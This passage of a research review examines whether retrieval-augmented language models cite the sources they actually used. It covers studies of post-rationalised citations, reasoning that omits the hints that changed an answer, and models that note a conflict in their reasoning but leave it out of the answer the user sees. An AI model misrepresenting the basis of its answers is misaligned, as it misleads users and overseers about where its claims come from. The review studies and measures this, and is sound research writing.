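In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people checked the citations of four generative search engines, including Bing Chat. On average, 74.5 percent of citations supported their statements, and about half of all statements were fully supported. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have a smaller share of supporting citations, so users could not judge an answer's sources by how useful it seemed. Later audits also found unsupported citations in newer products, and reported problems that the early audit did not score, such as unsuitable sources.

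| Audit | Date | Systems | What it scored | Accuracy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | published 2023 | four search engines | citations and statements | not scored | 74.5% of citations support their statement |
| Magesh and colleagues | March–May 2024 | three legal tools, GPT-4 | correctness, then legal authority | merged with support: 20–65% of the tools' answers passed both | no separate figure |
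| SourceCheckup | published 2025 | several language models | support for medical statements | not scored | up to 90% of responses not fully supported |
| EBU and BBC | June–July 2025 | four assistants | accuracy, sourcing and other qualities of news answers | major problems in 20% of answers | serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers |
| Seo and colleagues | March–April 2026 | ten models with web search | fidelity, suitability and alignment of citations | not scored | 61.2% of citations fully supported |

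The 74.5 and 61.2 percent in the last column come from studies that used different questions and judging methods, so they don't show a decline. Liu, Zhang and Liang used human judges, while Seo and colleagues used a language model and a five-point scale. Only the news audit reports accuracy and sourcing as separate rates, so the audits can't show in general how often a right answer has a bad citation.

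The results also go out of date quickly. Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change during their study, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. Seo and colleagues warn that their ranking of providers could reverse within three months. They also tested the models through APIs with their own prompt, so people who use the companies' apps may see different answers.

Auditors often choose hard questions. Magesh and colleagues tested companies' claims that retrieval had solved hallucination, and they say their rates are not estimates for lawyers' everyday questions. Seo and colleagues picked subjects on which businesses have a reason to mislead people and left out fields where questions have a single correct answer, such as mathematics. Users will probably see fewer bad citations than these audits suggest when they ask for simple facts, such as the capital of Germany, though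 they may see just as many when they ask which supplement to buy.

All five audits compare finished answers with their sources but do not determine what the model used to write them. The Grok answer about YOLO failed on fidelity because the tutorial it cited lacked the numbers. If Grok had cited the 2016 paper instead, the citation would probably have passed that test, even if Grok had not used the paper to write the answer.

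## Tests of whether a model used the source it cites

Researchers test whether a model used the source it cites by changing the text the model receives, or its internal activations, and checking whether the answer or the citation changes too.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

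- The cited document is in the model's context.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

The claim that a cited document has to support is the whole proposition, not just the words next to the citation. For example, a model may write that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world and attach its citation to the word "tallest". A document that merely contains that word doesn't support the claim.

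The third condition is the hardest to test, and Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences from it. If someone changes the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from a second document or from memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. The researchers tested only the second consequence, because an unchanged statement in the first case doesn't show whether the model reached it another way.

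### Copying the answer into another passage

One test used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model received real search questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put the article in the context and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article as well as the two original passages.

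| Passage that received the copied words | Cases | Words reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage that the answer had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only the cases in which the words reappeared, since otherwise there was no citation to compare.

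The paper's highest figure, 57 percent, is the share of cases in which the model cited a passage after researchers had planted part of the model's own answer there. The abstract presents this as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Command R+ also cites an average of three of the five passages for each statement. In the Apollo Creed example, it added a bad citation but kept the original ones, which may have been faithful.

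Wallat and colleagues checked whether the model could have drawn its answers from the altered passages. When the model had cited an altered passage, they gave it only that passage, and it repeated its original wording in 14 to 21 percent of cases. With the passages it had first cited, it did so in about 30 to 40 percent. The difference suggests that most altered passages did not contain the claim. But the low rate for the passages it had first cited shows that the model's wording was unstable, which makes any test that depends on repeated wording noisy.

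### A control and a stricter format

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could not add the altered passage to a list of citations. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

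They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the passage even without the copied words, so they subtract:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the copied words − share citing it without them

For relevant passages that the answer had not cited, the second share is zero almost by definition, because removing the copied words restores the original context and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. For random passages they measured it, and models cited the passage without the copied words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

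The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the altered passage scores between 79 and 90 percent, but the unaltered passage scores 100 percent, so the high rate alone is not cause for alarm. The 55 percent from Wallat and colleagues avoids this problem because they counted only citations for the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan found a rate between 10.6 and 19.7 percent when they counted in a similar way.

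They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The comparison therefore helps test whether training for accuracy also improves citations. The table gives attributable rates for relevant passages that the answer did not cite.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
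|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

All of these rates are far below 57 percent. Both studies used Natural Questions, so the type of question does not explain the gap there. But they differed in model, citation format and counting method. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues left out those in which the copied words did not reappear. It is unclear how much each difference matters. The rates also vary about fivefold between sets of questions, so no single figure describes even one model.

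None of the agents was significantly better than the model it came from, and R-Search was significantly worse on the web pages, by 3 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that training a model to answer correctly teaches it nothing about citing honestly. This is plausible, since the rewards never depended on citations, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. An improvement that large would halve the rate on Natural Questions and was impossible on the web pages, where the original model's rate was only 2.9 percent. The experiment might therefore have missed a reduction of a third.

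The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but this experiment gave them five fixed passages and required them to answer immediately. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model, so the two models' remaining answers may not be comparable.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan write that their model knew who played the Joker and then cited the article about the cartoon. Their test shows only that the citation changed. The article about Ledger was in the context both times, so the model may have read his name there and then chosen a passage number by matching words. In that case, the answer came from a document in the context, but not the one the model cited.

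The opposite error is also possible. A model could pass the test with a post-rationalised citation if it answered from memory, then searched carefully for a passage whose meaning matched and ignored the copied words. The test can therefore show that a model's citations follow surface wording, but not that its answers come from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the copying, the altered passage did contain words from the answer. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

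The altered passages also don't support the claims, so the new citations are incorrect as well as unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan think a reader who opened one would be reassured to find the expected wording, but most readers would probably be puzzled by a cartoon summary that ends with the stray words "Heath Ledger plays the".

The more realistic risk comes from unaltered passages. A model that chooses citations by matching words will usually choose correctly, because a passage that shares the answer's words usually supports it. It will go wrong when a passage shares those words but doesn't support the answer, such as a contract clause that mentions the 30-day notice period only to list exceptions to it. Users would have reason to care about those errors even if they had no interest in how the model works.

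### Inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it adds a citation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", for example, one run included a document saying that Kampala is the capital, and the other included a document about something else. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much more likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which would start a citation, than a full stop.

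score = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

If the preference was 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the copied values would have restored 3 points of the 6-point difference, giving a score of 0.5.

Both runs used the same question, but changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in it was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model had marked the name as one that also appears in the document. The model's internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

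This would explain why citations move when researchers copy a few words, but the evidence has gaps. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell a good document from a bad one just by matching the name. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't map the process that produces the answer, which they would need to do to show that it is separate from the process that produces the citation. They studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

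They showed that the parts of the model they identified affect citing. Strengthening them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But restoring citations this way doesn't necessarily make the document matter more to the answer.

### Changing the fact in the document

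A more direct test of where an answer came from is to change the fact in the document. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. The researchers replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the model again. They counted the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

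When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. But when the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory by this test. The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen models, from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, at 14 billion parameters. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for between 89 and 100 percent of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers could therefore tell almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

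The results depend heavily on how the researchers edit the text. At first they left the passages' titles alone, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The size of the change matters too. The same model's rate was 4.6 percent when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off.

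That pattern suggests the test partly measures good judgement. A model that reads in a document that a film dates from 1777 and rejects the date has used the document, but the test counts its answer as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims made from memory with entailment classifiers, which did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so any check of support will pass. This is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the original number from the passages. The cited passage therefore never contained the number that the model gave from memory. A careful reader would see that 1952 in the passage doesn't support 1977 in the answer, so missing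 the contradiction is a weakness of the classifiers.

### When memory and document agree

In ordinary use, a document and a model's memory usually agree. If either alone could have produced the answer, the answer is overdetermined, and the question of which one caused it may have no simple answer.

Suppose the committee list in the context gives 14 members. The table shows what four models answer with the list, without it, and with the list changed to give 15.

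| Model | List says 14 | No list | List says 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the list and remembers nothing | 14 | cannot say | 15 |
| Remembers 14 and ignores the list | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Remembers 14 but follows the list | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Remembers 14 and rejects a list that disagrees | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If a model has memorized the answer, 14, deleting the list won't change its answer, even if it had read the list closely. Changing the number in the list identifies the models that follow it, because their answers change too. But neither test can distinguish a model that ignores the list from one that reads it and rejects it.

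Many real answers seem to be overdetermined, meaning that the model could have taken them from either its memory or the passage. Abbas and colleagues could compare 425 claims by Qwen2.5-7B with what the model answered when it had no passages. For 220 of them, it produced the original number from memory. In 191 of those 220 cases, or 45 percent of all the claims compared, it still followed the passage when the number there was edited.

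The definition by Wallat and colleagues doesn't determine whether a citation is faithful in such a case. The model would have given the same answer without the document, but a different document would have changed the answer. Editing the document at least shows whether the model will follow a new list, even when nobody can tell what produced the original 14.

### Deleting passages and tracing influence

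*ContextCite* (2024) estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an answer the model has already written. It starts from the probability the model assigns to the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Deleting a sentence that mattered should lower this probability, and researchers usually measure the drop in log probability.

Suppose a membership list and meeting minutes both show that a committee has 14 members, and a model answers "14".

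| Documents in the context | Probability of "14" | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| List and minutes | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| List only | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Minutes only | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| Neither | 0.09 | −2.41 |

Averaging over all four combinations of keeping or deleting the list and the minutes measures each document's effect better than deleting one at a time. The logarithm averages −0.12 with the list and −1.29 without it, so the list scores about 1.17. The minutes score about 1.13 by the same method. Deleting only the list lowers the logarithm by 0.06, and deleting only the minutes lowers it by 0.02, so a test that deletes one document at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

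*ContextCite* works similarly. A long context has too many combinations of parts to try them all, so the method deletes parts at random, usually over 32 to 256 runs, and fits a simple model that gives most parts little or no weight.

Randomly deleting documents can reveal that two of them support the same answer, but it doesn't remove what the model has memorized. If the model had memorized the number and gave "14" a probability of 0.85 with neither document present, both documents would score close to zero. The scores would be the same whether or not the model used the documents.

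Abbas and colleagues tested whether *ContextCite* could tell which of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory and which came from the passages. The chance that it ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages was 0.507, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *ContextCite* estimates how much a passage contributed, not whether the answer would have been the same without it, so this result doesn't make the method useless. The test also included only 35 claims from memory, and it counted a claim as coming from memory if the model had rejected an edited passage, which is not quite the same as ignoring the original one.

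*SelfCite* (2025) uses deletion to train a model to cite better. The training is self-supervised, meaning that its signal comes from the model's own probabilities, not from human labels. A citation earns a higher reward if deleting the cited sentences makes the answer less likely, and if keeping only those sentences leaves it about as likely as before. In the committee example, citing both the list and the minutes would score much higher on the deletion part of the reward than citing the list alone. But if the model already remembers the number, deleting the right source hardly changes the probability, so the reward is of little help in choosing which source to cite. *SelfCite* reports citation recall, precision and F1, which measure only support, so a better score would not by itself show that the citations were more faithful.

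MIRAGE, the method in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), needs access to the model's internals. It finds the words of an answer whose probabilities shift when the context is present, then traces those shifts back to words in the documents using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. It needs much less computation than *ContextCite*, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass for each claim. But if the model is already confident about a number from memory, the context barely changes the number's probability, so MIRAGE has little to trace. Abbas and colleagues did not test MIRAGE, so their results don't show whether it would do better.

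The best signals found also compare the model with and without its context, but only at the disputed number rather than over the whole sentence. They scored about 0.79 on average, but they mostly detect what the model already knew. On claims where Qwen2.5-7B could give the answer without passages, the score fell to 0.65.

A product could use such a signal to warn readers that a claim may have come from memory. At best, 45 percent of the warnings in this experiment would have been right. If a missed case is c times as bad as a false warning, a warning pays only when its chance of being right is above

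1 ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and none of the six models reached it. With c = 3, the threshold is 25 percent, and warnings would have cut the total harm from errors by 32 percent for the largest Qwen model but by less than 8 percent for each of the others. Whether warnings are worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a false source does, which none of these studies measured.

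### Whether written reasoning shows the basis

The steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers may not show which document it used. Wallat and colleagues regard both citations and written reasoning as forms of self-explanation, and point to evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

The best-known evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, the written reasoning often didn't mention the hint, so a user reading it wouldn't have learned what changed the answer.

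In these experiments, as in the tests that edit a document, a changed answer is good evidence that the hint had an effect. The experiments show that written reasoning can be incomplete, but not that the steps it contains are usually false. They also leave out overdetermined cases, in which the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

Khan and Bhuyan describe a similar result for two of the search agents they tested, Search-R1 and ReSearch. *VERITAS*, a 2025 study, found that these agents' reasoning did not always match the searches they ran, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this failure is different from citing the wrong passage. An agent could describe its searches accurately and still attach the wrong source, or reason badly and cite the right one.

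A model's answer can sometimes show what it relied on. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, edited passages put the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* in 2029. The largest Qwen model repeated the date, then added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error in the source. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both the passage's value and its own, along with an objection to the source. The smaller models almost never did so. A reader of such an answer learns both the document's value and why it may be wrong.

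Wallat and colleagues suggest making this routine by letting models cite "model memory" as a source, or omit the citation when they have not used a document. Developers would still have to test whether the label was accurate, since a model could attach it to the wrong claims just as it can cite the wrong passage.

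## When the document and the model's knowledge disagree

If the committee list in the context gives 12 members and the model learned in training that there are 14, an answer with a single number cannot match both sources. The better choice depends on what the user wants to know and how often each source is right.

### How much there is to gain from choosing well

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The document gives the right one 90 percent of the time, the model's memory gives the right one 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

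| Document | Memory | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The document and the model's memory disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the document is right in 69 percent of those (18 ÷ 26). A model would be right 90 percent of the time if it always followed the document, 80 percent if it always followed its memory, and 98 percent if it picked the right source in every disagreement.

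Imperfect arbitration can be worse than none. If the model picks the right source in a share r of the disagreements, its accuracy is

72% + 26% × r

which is above 90 percent only if r is above 69 percent. A model that picks correctly two times out of three would do better if it never questioned the document.

When the document is poor, following memory is more accurate instead. A document that is right only 60 percent of the time disagrees with memory in 44 percent of cases and is right in 27 percent of those. Following it gives 60 percent accuracy, following memory still gives 80, and perfect arbitration gives 92.

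In practice, errors in the document and in the model's memory are often not independent. If the outdated list was also in the training data, both will give 12, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### How models chose in 2024

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how six models handled such disagreements. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each paired with a document that contained the answer. The models answered each question first from memory, without the document, and then with the document, either intact or with the answer altered.

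Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. When given a document that listed 30 milligrams, it answered 30. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 45, the model answered 45, but when they changed it to 3 or 300, it went back to 20.

The first two columns of figures below are from their results. The last two apply each model's rates to the worked example, assuming the model is right whenever both sources are.

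| Model | Right when only the document was right | Right when only memory was right | Example, good document (90%) | Example, poor document (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 58.5% | 92.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 43.6% | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 38.8% | 90.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 32.7% | 90.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 23.7% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
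| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 20.8% | 87.9% | 64.2% |

With a good document, the best of the six models scores about three points higher than always following the document would, and two score lower. All six do worse with a poor document than with no document.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60 percent of the time, but Claude Opus did so only 31 percent of the time. The abstract by Wu and colleagues gives the higher rate for models in general. Their measure of "context bias" also needs careful reading. GPT-4o's score is 30.4 percent, half the 60.8 percent rate at which it adopted a false answer over a correct memory, apparently because the calculation also counts cases in which the document was right.

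Models were less likely to follow the document when it departed further from their own answer, and when they had given that answer a high probability. The researchers used this to build a simple method for choosing between the answer a model gives with the document and the one it gives without it. The method ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers of the same kind, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but when the document was right, the model kept its own wrong answer four times as often as before. The document was false in half of the conflicts used to measure accuracy, so the gain would be smaller where documents are mostly right.

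The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 followed the document less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text. A company that builds an assistant therefore partly decides for its users how closely the assistant follows a document, and the users usually don't see the instruction.

### When doubting the document pays

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, proposed that models should show "situated faithfulness", the ability to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong. Despite its name, this is a measure of answer accuracy:

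situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) ÷ 2

False documents can't help a model with a question it could not answer from memory, so the highest possible score is halfway between its accuracy from memory and 100 percent.

When the prompt simply told models to use the document, their accuracy fell sharply if the document was false. GPT-4o answered 90.7 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly without documents, 96.0 percent with true documents and 23.3 percent with false ones. A language model had written most of the false documents, but the researchers also collected mistaken Reddit posts by real people. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7 percent of those questions correctly from memory and 12.5 percent after reading the posts.

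Huang and colleagues then had the models write down both their own answer and the document's, reason about how far to trust each, and choose. For GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 51.7 to 69.5 percent. It also made the model reject some true documents. If a share w of documents is false, the extra doubt pays when

w > loss with true documents ÷ (loss with true documents + gain with false documents)

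| Questions | Accuracy from memory | With true documents | With false documents | Doubt pays if more than this share of documents is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 81.7% | 96.0% → 92.3% | 12.3% → 71.3% | 6% |
| FreshQA (includes facts that change) | 53.0% | 96.3% → 82.7% | 2.3% → 47.0% | 23% |
| ClashEval | 20.0% | 85.3% → 82.0% | 12.0% → 17.0% | 40% |

The more a model knows about a subject, the smaller the share of false documents needed to justify doubting them. With trivia, one false document in 17 is enough, but a model with little relevant knowledge gains hardly anything from consulting what it knows. For a private contract, the model has no knowledge of the terms and the document settles the answer, so doubt can only cause errors.

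Training can strengthen this kind of judgement in a weaker model, but it can also lower accuracy when the document is true. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer reasoning that reached the right answer over reasoning that reached the wrong one. On the trivia questions, the trained model was right 61.0 percent of the time with false documents, compared with 12.0 percent when it just read the document and answered. With true documents, it was right 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent.

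### Sticking to the document on request

Some users want the model to answer only from the document, without weighing it against its own knowledge. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 4,900 problems of three kinds, telling them to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

The unanswerable contexts are on the right subject but lack the answer. One question asks whether more people in Dallas carpooled or took transit in 2009, but the text has figures only for 2015. The model should reply "unknown". The inconsistent contexts contain two documents that give different answers. For example, one calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and the other calls it William Shakespeare, and the model should reply "conflict". The counterfactual contexts support something false, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, and the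 model should choose that answer from a list.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Command R+ | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Phi-3 medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

The best models nearly always detected conflicts between two documents, at least when the prompt told them to look for this. They were much worse at reporting that the text had no answer. High accuracy on the original text did not predict this ability. Phi-3 medium answered 75.8 percent of questions correctly when the text was intact, close to the best model's 80.1 percent, but almost never replied "unknown" when the answer was missing.

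The instruction to watch for conflicts lowered accuracy on documents with no conflict, from 90 to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

On the counterfactual contexts, GPT-4o gave the document's answer only 47.5 percent of the time. Without any document, it answered 96.3 percent of the same science questions correctly. Ming and colleagues treat this as a serious gap in faithfulness, and people who answered some of the test questions found the document's answer 95 percent of the time. But the questions are about science, such as why a branch floats, and not about what the text claims. A user who wanted to understand floating would be better off with the answer that was scored as wrong. A careful person would probably write that the text attributes floating to magnetism and is wrong, but the multiple-choice format has no option for that.

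### What newer models do and what they disclose

Later studies have found both models that keep their own answers and models that follow the passage, often because the studies presented the conflict differently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent false passages, and models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, but the studies were also three years apart and used different models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

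Plausible falsehoods remain a problem for recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the context contained a highly plausible claim that contradicted that knowledge.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a Claude model, a Gemini model and two open-weight models, and recorded which answer they chose and whether they pointed out the conflict. The models usually chose the document's answer on every set of questions except FaithEval's. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models.

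GPT-5.4 also pointed out conflicts most often, well ahead of the other four. Gemini and the open-weight models often noted a conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the justification they gave the user. Claude mentioned conflicts far more often in the justification than in the reasoning. A developer who checks only the reasoning or only the justification would therefore misjudge how often a model detects a conflict.

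Every model was more likely to point out the conflict when it kept its answer from memory. Warnings are therefore rarest when the model has adopted a false claim from the document, which is when a user who wants the truth most needs them. On the psychology questions, the models were misled most often and gave the fewest warnings.

### Training models to follow documents

Developers can also train a model to stay closer to its documents. Most methods use pairs of answers, one that the document supports and one that it doesn't, and make the model more likely to give the supported one.

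Trust-Align, from DeCLaRe Lab, uses 19,000 such pairs, which the lab selected from 40,000 faulty answers for their severity. It aims to raise Trust-Score, which combines the correctness of supported claims, the quality of citations and the model's judgement about when to decline. Suppose the documents answer 60 of 100 questions, and a model declines 50, including 35 of the 40 unanswerable ones. It has answered 5 questions that it should have declined, and declined 15 that it could have answered. Trust-Score penalises both mistakes, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything.

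Song, Sim and Bhardwaj (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, report that 26 of 27 models trained this way clearly beat the alternatives. On three sets of questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 12.6, 36.0 and 17.7 points higher than with FRONT, an earlier training method. GPT-4o gained between 6.2 and 23.3 points from a subset of the data. Because these gains are in the combined score, we can't tell how much came from better answers and how much from better refusals. Accuracy could also have fallen without lowering the score, since Trust-Score ignores correct answers that the documents don't support.

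Duong and colleagues developed SCOPE for summaries and descriptions of tables. To produce realistic bad examples, they combine two versions of a model. One has practised the task and sees the input, while the other sees no input and writes only what is statistically likely. For each token, a weighted coin toss decides which version supplies it. The result is fluent text that drifts away from the input in places. They then train the model to prefer the human-written reference, y, to the bad example, y⁻, given the input c:

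loss = −log σ(β log[p(y | c) ÷ p₀(y | c)] − β log[p(y⁻ | c) ÷ p₀(y⁻ | c)])

Here p₀ is the probability before this stage of training, p is the current probability, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes from p₀ to p count. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the reference and halves that of the bad example, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Duong and colleagues report improvements of up to 14 percent on automatic measures of groundedness.

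*Context-DPO* (2024) applies the same kind of training to short answers, using documents that contradict well-known facts. It reports large gains in groundedness without harming the model's general abilities, but acknowledges limited testing on ordinary retrieval tasks.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took facts from the database Wikidata and used GPT-4o to write 10,000 short questions with matching passages, some of which state the fact falsely. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, a program scores them by fixed rules, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When a passage is false, the answer scored as correct is the one in the passage, so the model can't earn that reward from memory. A model can earn rewards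 for true final answers from memory, and those rewards did not make the search agents' citations more faithful.

The method, called CANOE, also rewards long answers indirectly. The program replaces the passage with the model's long answer and checks whether the model can still reach the right short answer. When the researchers rewarded only short answers, the model learned to copy fragments of the passage, and GPT-4o's rating of its longer answers fell to 23.5, from 64.3 before training.

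Si and colleagues compared three of these methods on Llama-3-8B. The first two columns count answers that match a false document. The third shows accuracy on ordinary questions with retrieved passages that may not contain the answer, and the fourth shows the share of news summaries with no unsupported statements.

| Training | False documents (ConFiQA) | False documents (FaithEval) | Ordinary questions | Grounded summaries |
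|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 64.2% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| SCOPE, trained on summaries | 64.6% | 55.7% | 46.2% | 70.3% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% |

Context-DPO did well on ConFiQA, a test built by its own developers, but it made the model follow FaithEval's false documents less often and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by a point. SCOPE helped most with summaries, the task it was trained on, but on Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered the ConFiQA score from 61.0 to 47.9 percent. CANOE improved every score in the comparison, though its developers ran that comparison and had trained it on false passages much like those in the tests.

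Groundedness improved more with training than with size. GPT-4o scored 42.7 percent on ConFiQA and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 57.9 percent, both below Llama without that training. Larger models have memorized more facts that can contradict a false document, which fits the earlier finding that bigger Qwen models follow edited passages less often.

CANOE did not damage what the model had learned, since the model still answered FaithEval's questions about as well as before when it had no document. But after training, it repeated the false document in FaithEval 74.6 percent of the time, up from 52.0 percent. This helps a user who wants to know what the document contains, but means many more wrong answers for one who wants to know why branches float.

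The tests also don't show whether CANOE makes a model less likely to decline to answer. In one example, a user asked what Greeks say when they break plates. The Qwen model without CANOE training replied that the passages don't mention it. The trained model found an American sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested that Greeks might say the same. Si and colleagues count this as an improvement. The guess is sensible and openly tentative, but a lawyer might have preferred to be told that the passages don't mention it.

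### Follow, override, flag or decline

A model that finds 12 in the list and 14 in its memory has four main options.

| Behaviour | Answer | For a user who asks what the list shows | For a user who asks how many members there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow silently | 12 | right | wrong if the list is out of date, with no warning |
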